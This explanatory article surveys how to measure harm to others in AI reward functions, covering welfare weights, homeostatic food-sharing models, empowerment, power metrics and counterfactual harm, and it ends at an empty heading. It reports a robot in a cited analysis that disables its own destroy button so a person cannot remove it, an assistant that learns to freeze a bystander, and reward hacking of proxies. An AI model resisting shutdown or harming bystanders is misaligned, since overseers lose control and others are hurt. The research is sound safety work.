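# Measuring harm to others for use in a reward function

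## An objective that counts the welfare of others

A reward function scores each action an artificial agent takes, and training adjusts the agent to maximise its total score. Most reward functions cover only the agent's own task, such as delivering a parcel or winning a game. Some researchers have proposed adding a second part that covers the welfare of others, meaning how well or badly things go for them, for their own sake. This requires a number for harm, which is a loss of welfare relative to a stated comparison, such as how things stood before the agent acted. Much of the difficulty is in calculating that number from things a computer can record.

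In *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), the economist Francis Edgeworth described people who are neither pure egoists nor pure utilitarians, and for whom the happiness of others "counts for a fraction". He wrote such a person's aim as P + λΠ, where P is the person's own utility (a number for how good an outcome is for someone), Π is the other party's utility, and λ is what he called the coefficient of effective sympathy. Edgeworth took it as an axiom that pleasure is measurable and that different people's pleasure can be measured on the same scale, but the designer of a reward function has to supply that measurement.

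The others are usually people, but they may also be animals or other AI systems. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) studied how five language models treat other models. In one of its seven settings, an agent's jobs fill a shared computing queue, and a second agent can run nothing unless the first gives up some of its places. Whether such models have any welfare is contested, and the study measured only behaviour, so a model that gives up its place may be pursuing some further goal of its own. An explicit objective at least states the trade-off between an agent's own task and the welfare of others.

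### The general form

Reinforcement learning is the usual way to train such agents. At each step, the world is in a state s, the agent takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a reward r(s, a, s′). A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Training looks for the policy with the largest expected total reward, where each reward is multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for a little over a third as much as an immediate one.

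An objective that counts others then has this form:

R(s, a, s′) = r_own(s, a, s′) + Σᵢ wᵢ · Wᵢ(s, a, s′)

R is the reward the agent learns from, and r_own is the part for its own task. The index i runs over the other agents. Wᵢ measures how the step changed agent i's welfare, and is negative if the step made things worse. The welfare weight wᵢ sets how much that change counts relative to the learning agent's own task. To count only harms, a designer can replace Wᵢ with −Hᵢ, where Hᵢ is a harm score that stays at zero unless agent i loses something.

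In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) developed several versions of this objective. They also put a weight on the agent's own reward, and called all the weights "caring coefficients". An agent with a coefficient of 1 on itself and 0 on everyone else ignores its effect on others, and an agent with 0 on itself ignores its own task. An agent seldom knows exactly what others want, so the formula averages over the reward functions that each of them might have. In one example, an agent in a workshop picks up a tool and carries it for the whole shift, long after finishing with it. If the objective includes the others' rewards, the agent has a reason to weigh the trouble of returning the tool against the delay that keeping it causes them.

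Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also tried counting the others' welfare only once, at the end, as the rewards the others can expect from the state the agent leaves the world in. If the outlook for the others is bad, the agent can then put off the penalty by never finishing. They proved that this loophole closes if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) kept the same general form. In both papers, the agent already has estimates of what others value, so Wᵢ doesn't have to be built from physical measurements.

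### Two agents and one supply of food

*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) presents a model small enough to work through by hand. Its setting comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal's finding that capuchin monkeys separated by a mesh will share food when only one of them has any. In the simulation, the Possessor has access to food and the Partner does not. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. At every step, High energy falls to Low with probability 0.1, and Low energy stays Low until that agent eats. The Possessor chooses between EAT, which sets its own energy to High, and PASS, which sets the Partner's energy to High. The Partner has no actions. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

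The reward comes from a theory of animal motivation. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, started from the fact that bodies keep quantities such as temperature and blood glucose near a setpoint. They defined the drive, D, as a number for how far the internal state is from where it should be:

D = (Σⱼ |gⱼ − hⱼ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

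Here hⱼ is the present level of quantity j, gⱼ is its setpoint, and n and m shape the curve. When n > m > 1, the same meal is worth more to a hungrier animal. The reward for an outcome is the fall in drive it causes, which is D before minus D after. Keramati and Gutkin noted that the drive can also take the form −ln p, where p is the probability of finding the organism in that state, so a rare and dangerous state has a high drive.

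The reward penalizes a temporary rise in drive only if later rewards are discounted. Suppose that an agent's drive rises from 3 to 10 and later returns to 3. The rewards are −7 and +7, which cancel without discounting. Keramati and Gutkin proved that with any discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also keeps the discounted sum of drives lowest. But the net penalty for a temporary rise can be small. With γ = 0.99, it is only 0.07 if the drive returns to 3 one step later and about 2.8 if it returns fifty steps later. If the drive belongs to somebody else, an agent can cause distress and quickly relieve it while barely lowering its score.

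For the food-sharing model Yoshida and Man used the logarithmic form, with a desirability of 0.95 for High and 0.05 for Low. A High state therefore has a drive of −ln 0.95, about 0.05, and a Low state has −ln 0.05, about 3.0. They then coupled the two agents:

D = D_possessor + w · D_partner, with w = 0.5

The Partner's hunger thus adds about 1.5 to the Possessor's drive, half of what the Possessor's own hunger adds. The total is 0.08 when both have eaten, 1.55 when only the Partner is hungry, 3.02 when only the Possessor is hungry and 4.49 when both are.

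With these figures, if the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, EAT keeps the Possessor safe and leaves the total at 1.55 after a single step. PASS feeds the Partner but gives the Possessor a one-in-ten chance of going hungry, for an average total of 0.37, so PASS is much better. If both are High, EAT is better, with an average total of 0.22 compared with 0.37 for PASS. If w is zero, PASS only exposes the Possessor to risk. Yoshida and Man likewise concluded from the full set of transitions that eating is always the best choice for the Possessor's own homeostasis.

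They trained Possessors under four conditions, with twenty runs of each.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive counts in the reward | Behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Seldom passes food; episodes stay short |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Much the same as "none" |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food very often; long episodes |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner is hungry; long episodes |

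The pattern held in two larger environments where agents had to walk to the food and carry it.

The failure of the cognitive condition can be explained by the reward function alone. Because the two drives add, the reward in the coupled conditions is the Possessor's own drive reduction plus 0.5 times the Partner's, which is the general objective with one other agent in it. In the cognitive condition w is zero, so the Possessor's reward gives it no reason to act on information about the Partner's need. The episode does end if the Partner starves, but a Possessor that keeps eating has a constant drive and gets a reward of zero at each step, so a longer episode does not increase its total reward. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as support for the view that care grows when an agent's homeostatic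 self extends to include others. The experiment is good evidence that information about need does not by itself produce help in agents of this kind, but it is weaker evidence for anything special about homeostasis.

*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated the comparison with a small hand-written controller instead of a trained network and found the same split. In the one-step version, the agent switches from eating to passing when the weight reaches about 0.91. Below that weight, the agent ends with an energy of 0.79 and its partner with 0.19. At a weight of 0.95, they end with 0.54 and 0.44. In a second task, where the agent has to fetch the food and carry it down a corridor, it already helps at a weight of 0.25 if energy drains slowly. If energy drains faster, the agent fails to rescue its partner in time at any weight up to 1. A designer therefore cannot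 tell from a welfare weight alone how much the agent will help.

*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026) supports the same main point in a different framework. It reports that agents that give little weight to their partner's welfare mostly keep refusing to cooperate, even after learning that the partner is cooperative.

In the affective condition, the problem is instead that the Possessor hands over more food than the Partner needs. Its reward depends on the Partner's hunger, which it cannot observe. By the one-step calculation above, giving too much is a sensible response to this ignorance. With w = 0.5, PASS is the better choice for a well-fed Possessor whenever the Partner has more than about a one-in-nine chance of being hungry, and the chance exceeds that two steps after the Partner's last meal. The surplus does not show up in the score,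 because a Partner that eats while its energy is High stays High. In the larger environment with a single corridor, energy is a continuous quantity with a setpoint of 0, and both too much and too little count as deviations. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024), an earlier workshop paper, reports that in this environment a Possessor that could not observe the Partner's energy fed the Partner regardless of its energy level, and that the Partner's drive varied widely.

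### From a partner's condition to a number

In all of these coupled conditions, the reward used the Partner's true energy, which Yoshida and Man say was "directly provided by the simulation engine". In a later experiment, they had the Possessor infer it from outward expressions. A designer working with real people or animals has no such engine and must get the number through a series of steps, each of which can fail.

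State variables, such as energy level, body temperature or the speed of an impact, each describe part of the other agent's actual condition. Sensors turn these variables into readings, and a function called the welfare map turns the readings into a harm score. The reward function multiplies the score by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward for the agent's own task. In the food-sharing model, the only state variable is energy, the reading equals the true energy level, and the welfare map is the negative logarithm.

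At the first link, the state variables may leave out what matters, as an energy level leaves out pain and fear. People may also disagree about whether the score should count pain, thwarted preferences, or damage to what Christov-Moore and colleagues call integrity, which is how well an agent stays clear of states from which it can no longer act or recover. At the second link, the sensor may be wrong or may capture less information than the state contains. At the third, the map may have the wrong shape, so that a missed meal scores nearly as badly as starvation. At the last link, a badly chosen weight can make a correct harm score count for too little or too much.

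Sensor errors can differ systematically between groups of people. Fingertip pulse oximeters, for example, estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood from light passing through the finger. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* (Martin, Doidge and colleagues, 2026) compared readings from five models with blood samples from 903 intensive-care patients in England. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with darker skin. This difference matters near a threshold. When the true saturation was 92% or below, the devices showed more than 94% in 1.2 to 26.9% of measurements for lighter skin, depending on the model, and in 7.6 to 62.2% for darker skin. An agent that scored harm from these readings would underrate the same shortage of oxygen more often in patients with darker skin, whatever weights its designer had chosen.

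A failed sensor link may stop an agent from helping. When Sanyal fed an incorrect signal for the partner's energy into his controller's coupling, leaving the weight and the planner unchanged, the agent stopped helping altogether.

Social scientists have long faced the same kind of chain. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) describes a measurement model as a statistical model that links things nobody can observe directly, such as socioeconomic status, to data that people can collect. Welfare can't be observed directly either. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI, separates debate about whether the definition captures the concept from debate about whether the instrument measures what the definition describes. This distinction helps locate faults. For example, the two-state energy variable in the food-sharing model is measured perfectly but can't register overfeeding, so the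 fault is in the definition and a better sensor would not help.

### Proxies

A harm score made in this way is a proxy, a measured quantity that a designer uses in place of the one that matters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under some ordinary, reference way of behaving. In a traffic simulation, for example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short commutes as long as the cars drive roughly as people do.

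The reference behaviour matters because training changes behaviour. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its goal once someone optimises it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the difference between the true reward and the proxy the "proxy gap". It describes how optimisation can lead an agent to produce outputs that score well on the proxy while the true reward falls. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes cases where further optimisation becomes useless from cases where it does harm.

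Suppose that, in the corridor version of the food-sharing model, the designer cannot read the Partner's energy and counts delivered meals instead. As long as the Possessor delivers food only occasionally, more meals mean a better-fed Partner, and the count is a fair proxy. The Partner uses 0.003 units of energy per step and a meal supplies 0.1, so it needs about one meal every 33 steps. An agent rewarded for each meal has no reason to stop at that rate and would go on delivering food to a Partner already above its setpoint. In this environment, energy above 1 counts as a failure, just as energy below −1 does.

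## Deciding what counts as a loss: integrity, options or utility

A harm score needs a quantity that falls when someone is harmed. In the food-sharing model that quantity is energy, because the simulated animals have nothing else to lose. For people, the three main candidates are integrity (whether the person stays alive and able to act), options (what the person could still do or bring about) and utility (a number for how good the outcome is for the person, by some standard of welfare). A serious car crash lowers all three. An electric shock that causes pain but no injury lowers only utility, and locking someone in a comfortable room may leave their integrity intact while removing most of their options. The designer's choice of quantity therefore determines which losses the agent has reason to prevent.

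### Integrity, health and vulnerability

Christov-Moore and colleagues base their definitions on terminal states, in which an agent's sensors, actuators (the parts that act on the world) and policy have permanently stopped working. Death is the clearest example. Integrity is the extent to which an agent avoids such states, and an agent has lost it once it will end up in one whatever it does. Health is the probability of keeping integrity over some time horizon. An agent is sensitive to anything that can change how its sensors, actuators or policy work, and its vulnerability is the extent to which this sensitivity may reduce its integrity. For example, a robot that needs a clean lens to find its charging point is vulnerable to dust.

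The food-sharing rules are simple enough to calculate health from. If the Partner starts with High energy and nobody feeds it, it has a 0.1 chance of falling to Low at each step. Ten Low steps in a row end the episode, which can stand for death. To last twenty steps, the Partner must stay High for the first eleven, because a fall at step 11 makes step 20 the tenth Low one. Its health, measured as the probability of lasting twenty steps, is therefore 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. In their earlier workshop version, Yoshida and Man ended the episode once ten steps had passed after the fall, which gives 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35.

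The horizon matters much more than this detail of counting. The unfed Partner has a health of 1 over nine steps, because it cannot starve that fast, and about 0.01 over fifty steps. Over twenty steps its health is 0.31, but a single meal at step 10 raises that to 0.9.

If the Partner ate every ten steps, its health would stay at 1, because it could never reach ten Low steps in a row. But it would be hungry about a third of the time. Yoshida and Man's reward uses a drive that jumps when the Partner goes hungry and stays high until the next meal, even though its health does not change. An agent that protected only health could leave others hungry, cold or frightened as long as they survived.

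The case for integrity is that it covers the gravest harms and applies to animals and machines as well as people, without requiring a theory of what they feel or want. Terminal events are also fairly easy to recognise. Health is harder to measure because it is a forecast, which needs a predictive model.

Christov-Moore and colleagues also describe irreversibility as a matter of degree, proportional to the time and energy needed to undo a change. Smashing a glass jar is much harder to reverse than taking off its lid. A designer could use the same idea to score nonfatal injuries, from a sprain that heals in a week to a severed finger.

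Christov-Moore and colleagues count a state as terminal if the affected agent cannot recover from it alone, even if someone else could restore them. On a strict reading, an unconscious person in a burning house has already lost their integrity, so a rescue robot would gain no reward by carrying them out. To avoid this, the designer has to include possible help from others when calculating health.

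### Empowerment and choice

The best-known measure of options is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect what happens next:

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the agent's action or sequence of actions, S′ is the resulting state, and I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing the action reduces an observer's uncertainty about the result. The maximum is over all the ways the agent might choose its actions. If each action always leads to the same state, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. A person who can walk to any of eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and a person who can reach only two has 1 bit.

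Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, explain the appeal of this measure by noting that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and would also rather be rich, healthy and free. They see preparedness as a common element in these preferences. They also treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death.

An agent in a terminal state has zero empowerment because nothing it does has any effect, but an agent can also have zero empowerment without being in a terminal state. The Partner in the food-sharing model has no actions, so its empowerment is zero whether it is well fed or starving. A person with complete paralysis would also score close to zero, and an agent that counted only lost options as harm would have almost no reason to protect that person.

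*Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning Without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) used a simpler measure, called choice. The aim was to build a helper that could assist another agent, the leader, without knowing the leader's goals. Turner and colleagues had already shown theoretically that, for most possible goals, the best policy tends to keep more future states within reach. It is therefore reasonable to guess that more choice will help an agent whose goals are unknown, though this isn't guaranteed for any particular goal.

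The leader's choice can be estimated in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach within a set number of steps. Entropic choice is the entropy, or spread, of the states where it may end up. Immediate choice is the entropy of its next action and is much quicker to compute.

In one experiment, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader averaged 19% of the maximum immediate choice and 4% of the maximum reward with a partner that moved at random, compared with 55% and 94% with a cooperative partner. A helper trained only to raise the leader's immediate choice helped the leader about as much as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, helpers trained on choice protected the leader better than those trained on its reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because choice gives a signal at every step, whereas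 the leader is caught only occasionally.

The measure failed when the leader's apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor. With a short look-ahead and a high discount factor, the helper stood in the entrance and kept the leader out, because the leader would have few options inside. A longer look-ahead fixed the problem in this small grid, but the same failure could occur whenever someone wants to be in a place with few exits, such as a cinema seat or a hospital bed.

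The two entropy measures, entropic choice and immediate choice, also have separate faults. Entropic choice can't distinguish control from chance. If a faulty wheelchair carries its user at random to one of four places, the spread of outcomes is 2 bits although the user controls nothing. Empowerment is zero here, because it subtracts the part of the spread that the user's actions don't explain. Immediate choice depends on how unpredictable a person's next move is, so someone walking straight towards the one thing they want scores near zero, however many other paths are open.

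### When helping one person disempowers another

A measure of one person's options leaves out everyone else's. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested the consequences in small grid worlds with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The two simulated humans each earned a reward for reaching a goal square, and both could stand on it at once, so they were not competing. Boxes trapped the user in a corner. The assistant did not know either human's goal, and its training rewarded it only for increasing the user's options.

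Yang and colleagues used four versions of that objective: an estimate of empowerment that assumed the user moves at random, the variance of the places where the user might end up, discrete choice, and entropic choice. They also varied the assistant's abilities across four settings. In two, it had a body and could push boxes, and in one of these it could also pull them. In the other two, it had no body and could move any box, and in one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four steps.

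The bystander lost empowerment and reward with all four objectives in all four example grids. In one grid, the assistant freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway, where the box trapped the bystander. Yang and colleagues note that moving aside without pushing the box would have helped the user just as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on, though its objective did not include the bystander.

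Yang and colleagues then varied the positions of the key and the goal in the hallway grid to make 110 layouts. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway, and the assistant could not push the box across. The researchers chose these layouts because they contain a bottleneck, so these rates do not show how often the problem would arise in a real home or hospital.

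Adding the bystander's empowerment to the objective raised that empowerment in 52% of the same 106 layouts and did not change it significantly in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. Yang and colleagues also point out that with many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

The failure occurred because the objective left out the bystander, in effect giving them a welfare weight of zero. The bystander's measured empowerment fell along with their reward, so the measure detected the harm. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument for counting everyone affected than against measuring harm by options.

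### Power as the number of attainable goals

Empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, including those that nobody would care about. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed counting goals instead. For every goal g that a person might have, their method estimates the probability V(g) that the person would reach it if they tried. Power is then

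W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all possible goals and ζ, which they set at 2, rewards reliability. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. If they can only choose between two coin tosses, with four different outcomes in all, each goal has a probability of one half. The sum is 4 × ¼ = 1, and the power is zero.

The estimate of V(g) allows for human error, so more options are not always better. Heitzig and Potham calculated that the best number of options is roughly (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the option that suits their goal. With β = 3 and ζ = 2, that is about 19. An agent that maximised empowerment would keep adding options. They also trained a robot on this objective in a grid where a locked door confined a human. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and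 moved out of the way, without any information about where the human wanted to go.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has much more empowerment when they can reach none of their goals than when they can reach any of them. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One robot blocks all four goals and gives the person a board of seven switches that do nothing useful. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which makes eight possibilities, or 3 bits, so three steps give 3 × 3 = 9 bits of empowerment. Another robot freezes the board and lets the person reach any of the goals. This allows only 13 distinguishable courses of events, or 3.7 bits.

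Ruiz-Serra and colleagues built that example to make the two measures disagree. They also compared the measures in 50,000 randomly generated states where every outcome was a possible goal, a condition that favours agreement. The rank correlation between empowerment and a quantity that rises with power averaged 0.58, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Even under this condition, one measure is only a rough substitute for the other.

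Counting goals creates a new problem because the formula treats them all alike. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived a closely related formula from axioms, one of which requires that a person's power depend only on how many goals they can reach and how reliably, not on which goals those are. Suppose that somebody can reach any of 1,024 goals with certainty, which is 10 bits of power. If one goal becomes impossible, their power falls by about 0.0014 bits, whether that goal was visiting a certain car park or seeing their children.

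As a remedy, Heitzig and Potham mention weighting the goals by how likely the person is to hold them. The agent then needs beliefs about what people want, which the method was meant to avoid.

The measure also counts losing the robot as harm to people. Heitzig and Potham analysed a robot that can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. Under most settings, it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because destruction would permanently deprive the human of its help. A person who wants to get rid of the robot is then prevented from doing so, even though they gain power by this measure.

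### Utility and three theories of welfare

Integrity and options describe a person's situation but don't measure how good it is for them. Utility is meant to measure that, but the number depends on what makes a life go well. Philosophers commonly divide answers to that question into three groups, following Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

Experience theories hold that only what a person feels can make their life better or worse, so harm is more suffering or less enjoyment. Edgeworth applied his coefficient of sympathy to this kind of utility. The main attraction of these theories is that pain counts as harm even if it affects nothing else. The best-known objection comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in, which suggests that they care about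 more than how life feels.

On a preference theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This can include things they never experience, so secretly reading somebody's diary may harm them even if they never find out. The agents of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, which average over the reward functions others might have, come closest to this view. A common difficulty is that people want things because of false beliefs, such as a drink they don't know is poisoned. Many versions of the theory therefore count what a person would want if they were well informed, which nobody can observe.

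According to objective-list theories, certain things are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Typical entries are health, knowledge, friendship and freedom. An outsider can check many of these, and a measure based on the list can count losses that the victim has learned to accept. But somebody has to choose the entries, and a person may reasonably reject one.

The capability approach, which began with the economist Amartya Sen, combines a concern for options with a view about which ones matter. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) explains that the approach distinguishes functionings, the things a person actually does or is, from capabilities, the functionings a person could really achieve and is free to choose. In Sen's example, a person who fasts and a person who has no food may be equally undernourished, but only the first could eat. A measure of their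 condition alone would rate them as equally badly off.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) turned this approach into definitions for AI systems. Under these definitions, an interaction can benefit a person by increasing their real freedom in certain central capabilities or by advancing their own life plans. This avoids the problem of the useless switchboard, since flipping a dead switch would not be a central capability. Heitzig and Potham object that a list of central capabilities is hard to compile and that an AI system would need a deep understanding of meaning to apply it. Their own measure requires only the structure of the world and a model of how people pursue goals, but as a result it treats the car park and the children alike.

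### Four cases that separate the candidates

In each of the following cases, the question is whether the event counts as a loss to the person.

| Case | Health | Options | Experience | Preference | Objective list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten seconds of pain without injury | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes, if unwanted | If the list includes freedom from pain |
| A vasectomy the patient wants | Slightly | Yes | Briefly | No | Depends on the list |
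| Comfortable, safe confinement | No | Yes, a large one | Depends how it feels | Yes, if the person wants to leave | If the list includes freedom |
| Death for a cause the person puts above survival | Yes | Yes | Usually | Not overall | Depends on the list |

Measures of integrity and of options both fail most clearly on pain without damage. If a care robot grips somebody's arm too hard but leaves no injury, the person's chance of surviving the year is unchanged, and a few seconds later they can do everything they could do before. This gap is easy to overlook because pain and damage usually come together. As Salge and colleagues observe, an animal that touches fire moves away because it feels pain, not because it has worked out the risk to its life. A designer who tested an integrity score mainly on accidents with injuries could easily conclude that it also covered pain.

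Whether surgery counts as a loss under an integrity score depends on the time horizon. Suppose a patient with an untreated tumour has a 70% chance of living five years. An operation carries a 1% risk of death, and those who survive it have a 95% chance of living five years. Surgery lowers health from nearly 1 to 0.99 when measured over the day of the operation, but raises it from 0.70 to 0.94 when measured over five years. The horizon also matters when measuring options, because the patient loses them under the anaesthetic and regains them afterwards.

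The vasectomy counts as a harm under both the health and options measures, however long the horizon, because it carries a small risk, does nothing to prolong life and may permanently remove the option of fathering children. The patient wants it because it removes that option, and only a preference theory takes this into account directly.

Integrity has the opposite weakness when a person is confined, because it can miss the loss. A locked room with food, medicine and no traffic may well improve a person's chance of surviving the year. The food-sharing model has the same gap, since its best outcome is a Partner that is always well fed but stays behind a mesh forever. Measures of options do capture the loss. In an example from Yang and colleagues, two agents are locked in separate rooms, and the one with a key has more empowerment.

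Whether confinement lowers a person's experienced welfare depends on the person. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites studies in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration. It also cites Martin Seligman's work on learned helplessness, the harm to mental health that can follow when people are forced into situations where their actions seem to make no difference. So a loss of options is often a sign of distress, but a guest who never tries the door won't notice that it is locked and so won't be distressed by it.

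The hardest case for integrity is somebody who values something above survival, such as a firefighter who goes back into a building or a patient who refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds. Christov-Moore and colleagues assume that an embodied agent's fundamental drive is to persist. This assumption is false for such people, and an agent that protected their integrity would have a reason to stop them by force. An agent that protected their options would have the same reason, because death ends all options. Heitzig and Potham expect a robot that maximises power to give a person the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that the person will most probably not use them. That is reasonable for somebody in a passing crisis, but the same policy would also keep the firefighter out of the building.

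A preference theory respects the firefighter's choice, but it needs a way to distinguish settled conviction from temporary despair, which may look the same to an observer.

### Choosing by what an agent can observe

A preference theory gives the most plausible verdicts on these four cases, but preferences are among the hardest things for an agent to know. Franzmeyer and colleagues point out that people's goals may be ambiguous or contradictory. Methods that infer goals from behaviour often need expert demonstrations and may find several goals that fit the same behaviour. Heitzig and Potham add that goals change. Yang and colleagues warn that optimising even a slightly inaccurate estimate of what somebody wants can lead to unsafe behaviour.

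Asking people how satisfied they are is easier, but their satisfaction can differ from what they can do for themselves. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of how people use AI assistants in practice, warns that systems optimised for users' short-term satisfaction may undermine their long-term empowerment. A student who gets finished essays from an assistant may be pleased every time and gradually lose the ability to write one.

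Options are easier to observe than preferences, though the measures differ in what they require. An agent can in principle estimate choice by watching how others move from state to state. But in the apple and tag experiments, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated it directly from the leader's policy, which nobody has for a real person. Empowerment also requires a list of the other agent's possible actions and a simulator to try them in. Power requires a model of how people would behave for each of their possible goals, and Heitzig and Potham warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate model.

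All of these measures also depend on how finely the designer describes the world. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues remark that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. If the description includes the position of every particle, an assistant can increase a person's measured options by letting them rearrange the dust.

Designers can use more than one quantity. An agent could treat falls in health and options as losses by default and accept a person's explicit consent as an exception. The vasectomy would then not count as harm, but the locked room still would. The agent would need only one answer about one action, rather than a full account of what the person values. Mistaken answers are manageable in simple cases. In Heitzig and Potham's analysis of a robot taking orders from somebody who errs 10% of the time, asking for confirmation once raises the person's chance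 of getting what they want, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. Asking a second time lowers it slightly.

Animals, infants and unconscious patients cannot consent, so either the defaults must apply or somebody else must decide for them. Pain needs a separate measurement in any case, because it can leave both health and options unchanged.

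## Deciding what the outcome is compared with

A person's welfare alone doesn't show whether an agent harmed them. A patient with a broken hip is equally badly off whether a care robot knocked them over or found them on the floor. A person can also be harmed and still be well off. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes a lottery winner who loses half the jackpot to a thief and is presumably still rich afterwards. A harm score therefore needs to compare the actual outcome with another outcome, called the baseline.

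The simplest baseline is how things were before the agent acted. This works for the lottery winner but not for a patient whose illness is getting worse. A drug that slows the decline still leaves the patient worse off than before, so it would score as harmful even though it helps.

### What would have happened otherwise

The counterfactual comparative account avoids this mistake. On this account, an action harms a person if and only if the person would have been better off, on balance, had the agent not performed it. Richens and colleagues describe this as the most widely accepted definition of harm.

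Not performing an action can mean many things, so Richens and colleagues require the designer to name a default action, ā, such as giving a placebo or following clinical guidelines. The harm done by an action a is then

h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here x is the context, such as the patient's medical history, y is the outcome that occurred, and U is the person's utility. The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have produced. Each term is the utility the person lost relative to y*, multiplied by the probability that y* would have happened to this person, given what did happen. Because no term can be negative, possible outcomes that would have been worse for the person don't offset those that would have been better.

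Calculating that probability requires a structural causal model, which computes each variable from its causes and background factors, such as unmeasured genes. The agent finds the background factors that fit what happened, keeps them fixed, replaces the action with the default and recalculates the outcome.

Before acting, the agent can average h over the possible outcomes to get an expected harm. Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit, b. Richens and colleagues proved that

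E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b] − E[h]

so the gain in expected utility over the default is the expected benefit minus the expected harm. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore willing to cause one more unit of harm for one more unit of benefit. To make it more reluctant, a designer can replace U with the harm-penalised utility

V = U − λh

where λ is the agent's harm aversion. The agent then needs 1 + λ units of extra benefit to make up for each extra unit of harm.

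### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the remaining 20%, who are allergic to it. Both have a recovery rate of 80%, so an agent that looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer either. Richens and colleagues state that doctors systematically favour Treatment 1, because it never kills anyone who would have lived without it.

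The causal model has three independent background factors. Half of all patients are robust enough to recover untreated, 40% are resistant to Treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to Treatment 2. Recovery has a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0, and the default action is no treatment. Expected harm is then the probability that a patient dies after treatment but would have recovered without it.

Under Treatment 1, the only patients who die are resistant and not robust. The disease would have killed them anyway, so the harm is zero. Under Treatment 2, all the allergic patients die, and half of them were robust, so the harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. But Treatment 2 saves more of the patients who would otherwise have died, so its benefit is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, compared with 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 for Treatment 1. The net gain is 0.3 for both, but with λ = 1 the harm-penalised utility is 0.8 for Treatment 1 and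 0.7 for Treatment 2.

Harm aversion can lead to more deaths. An improved Treatment 2 that cured 86% of patients and killed 14% would have a harm of 0.07. With λ = 1 it would score 0.79, still below Treatment 1, although it would save six more patients in every hundred. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, describe a debate in medicine about this trade-off. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the usual rule of treating patients whenever treatment improves the average outcome, which amounts to setting λ to zero. Mueller and Pearl would give harm more weight than benefit. The underlying disagreement is about whether a death the doctor caused is worse than one the doctor failed to prevent.

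### Harm aversion and risk aversion

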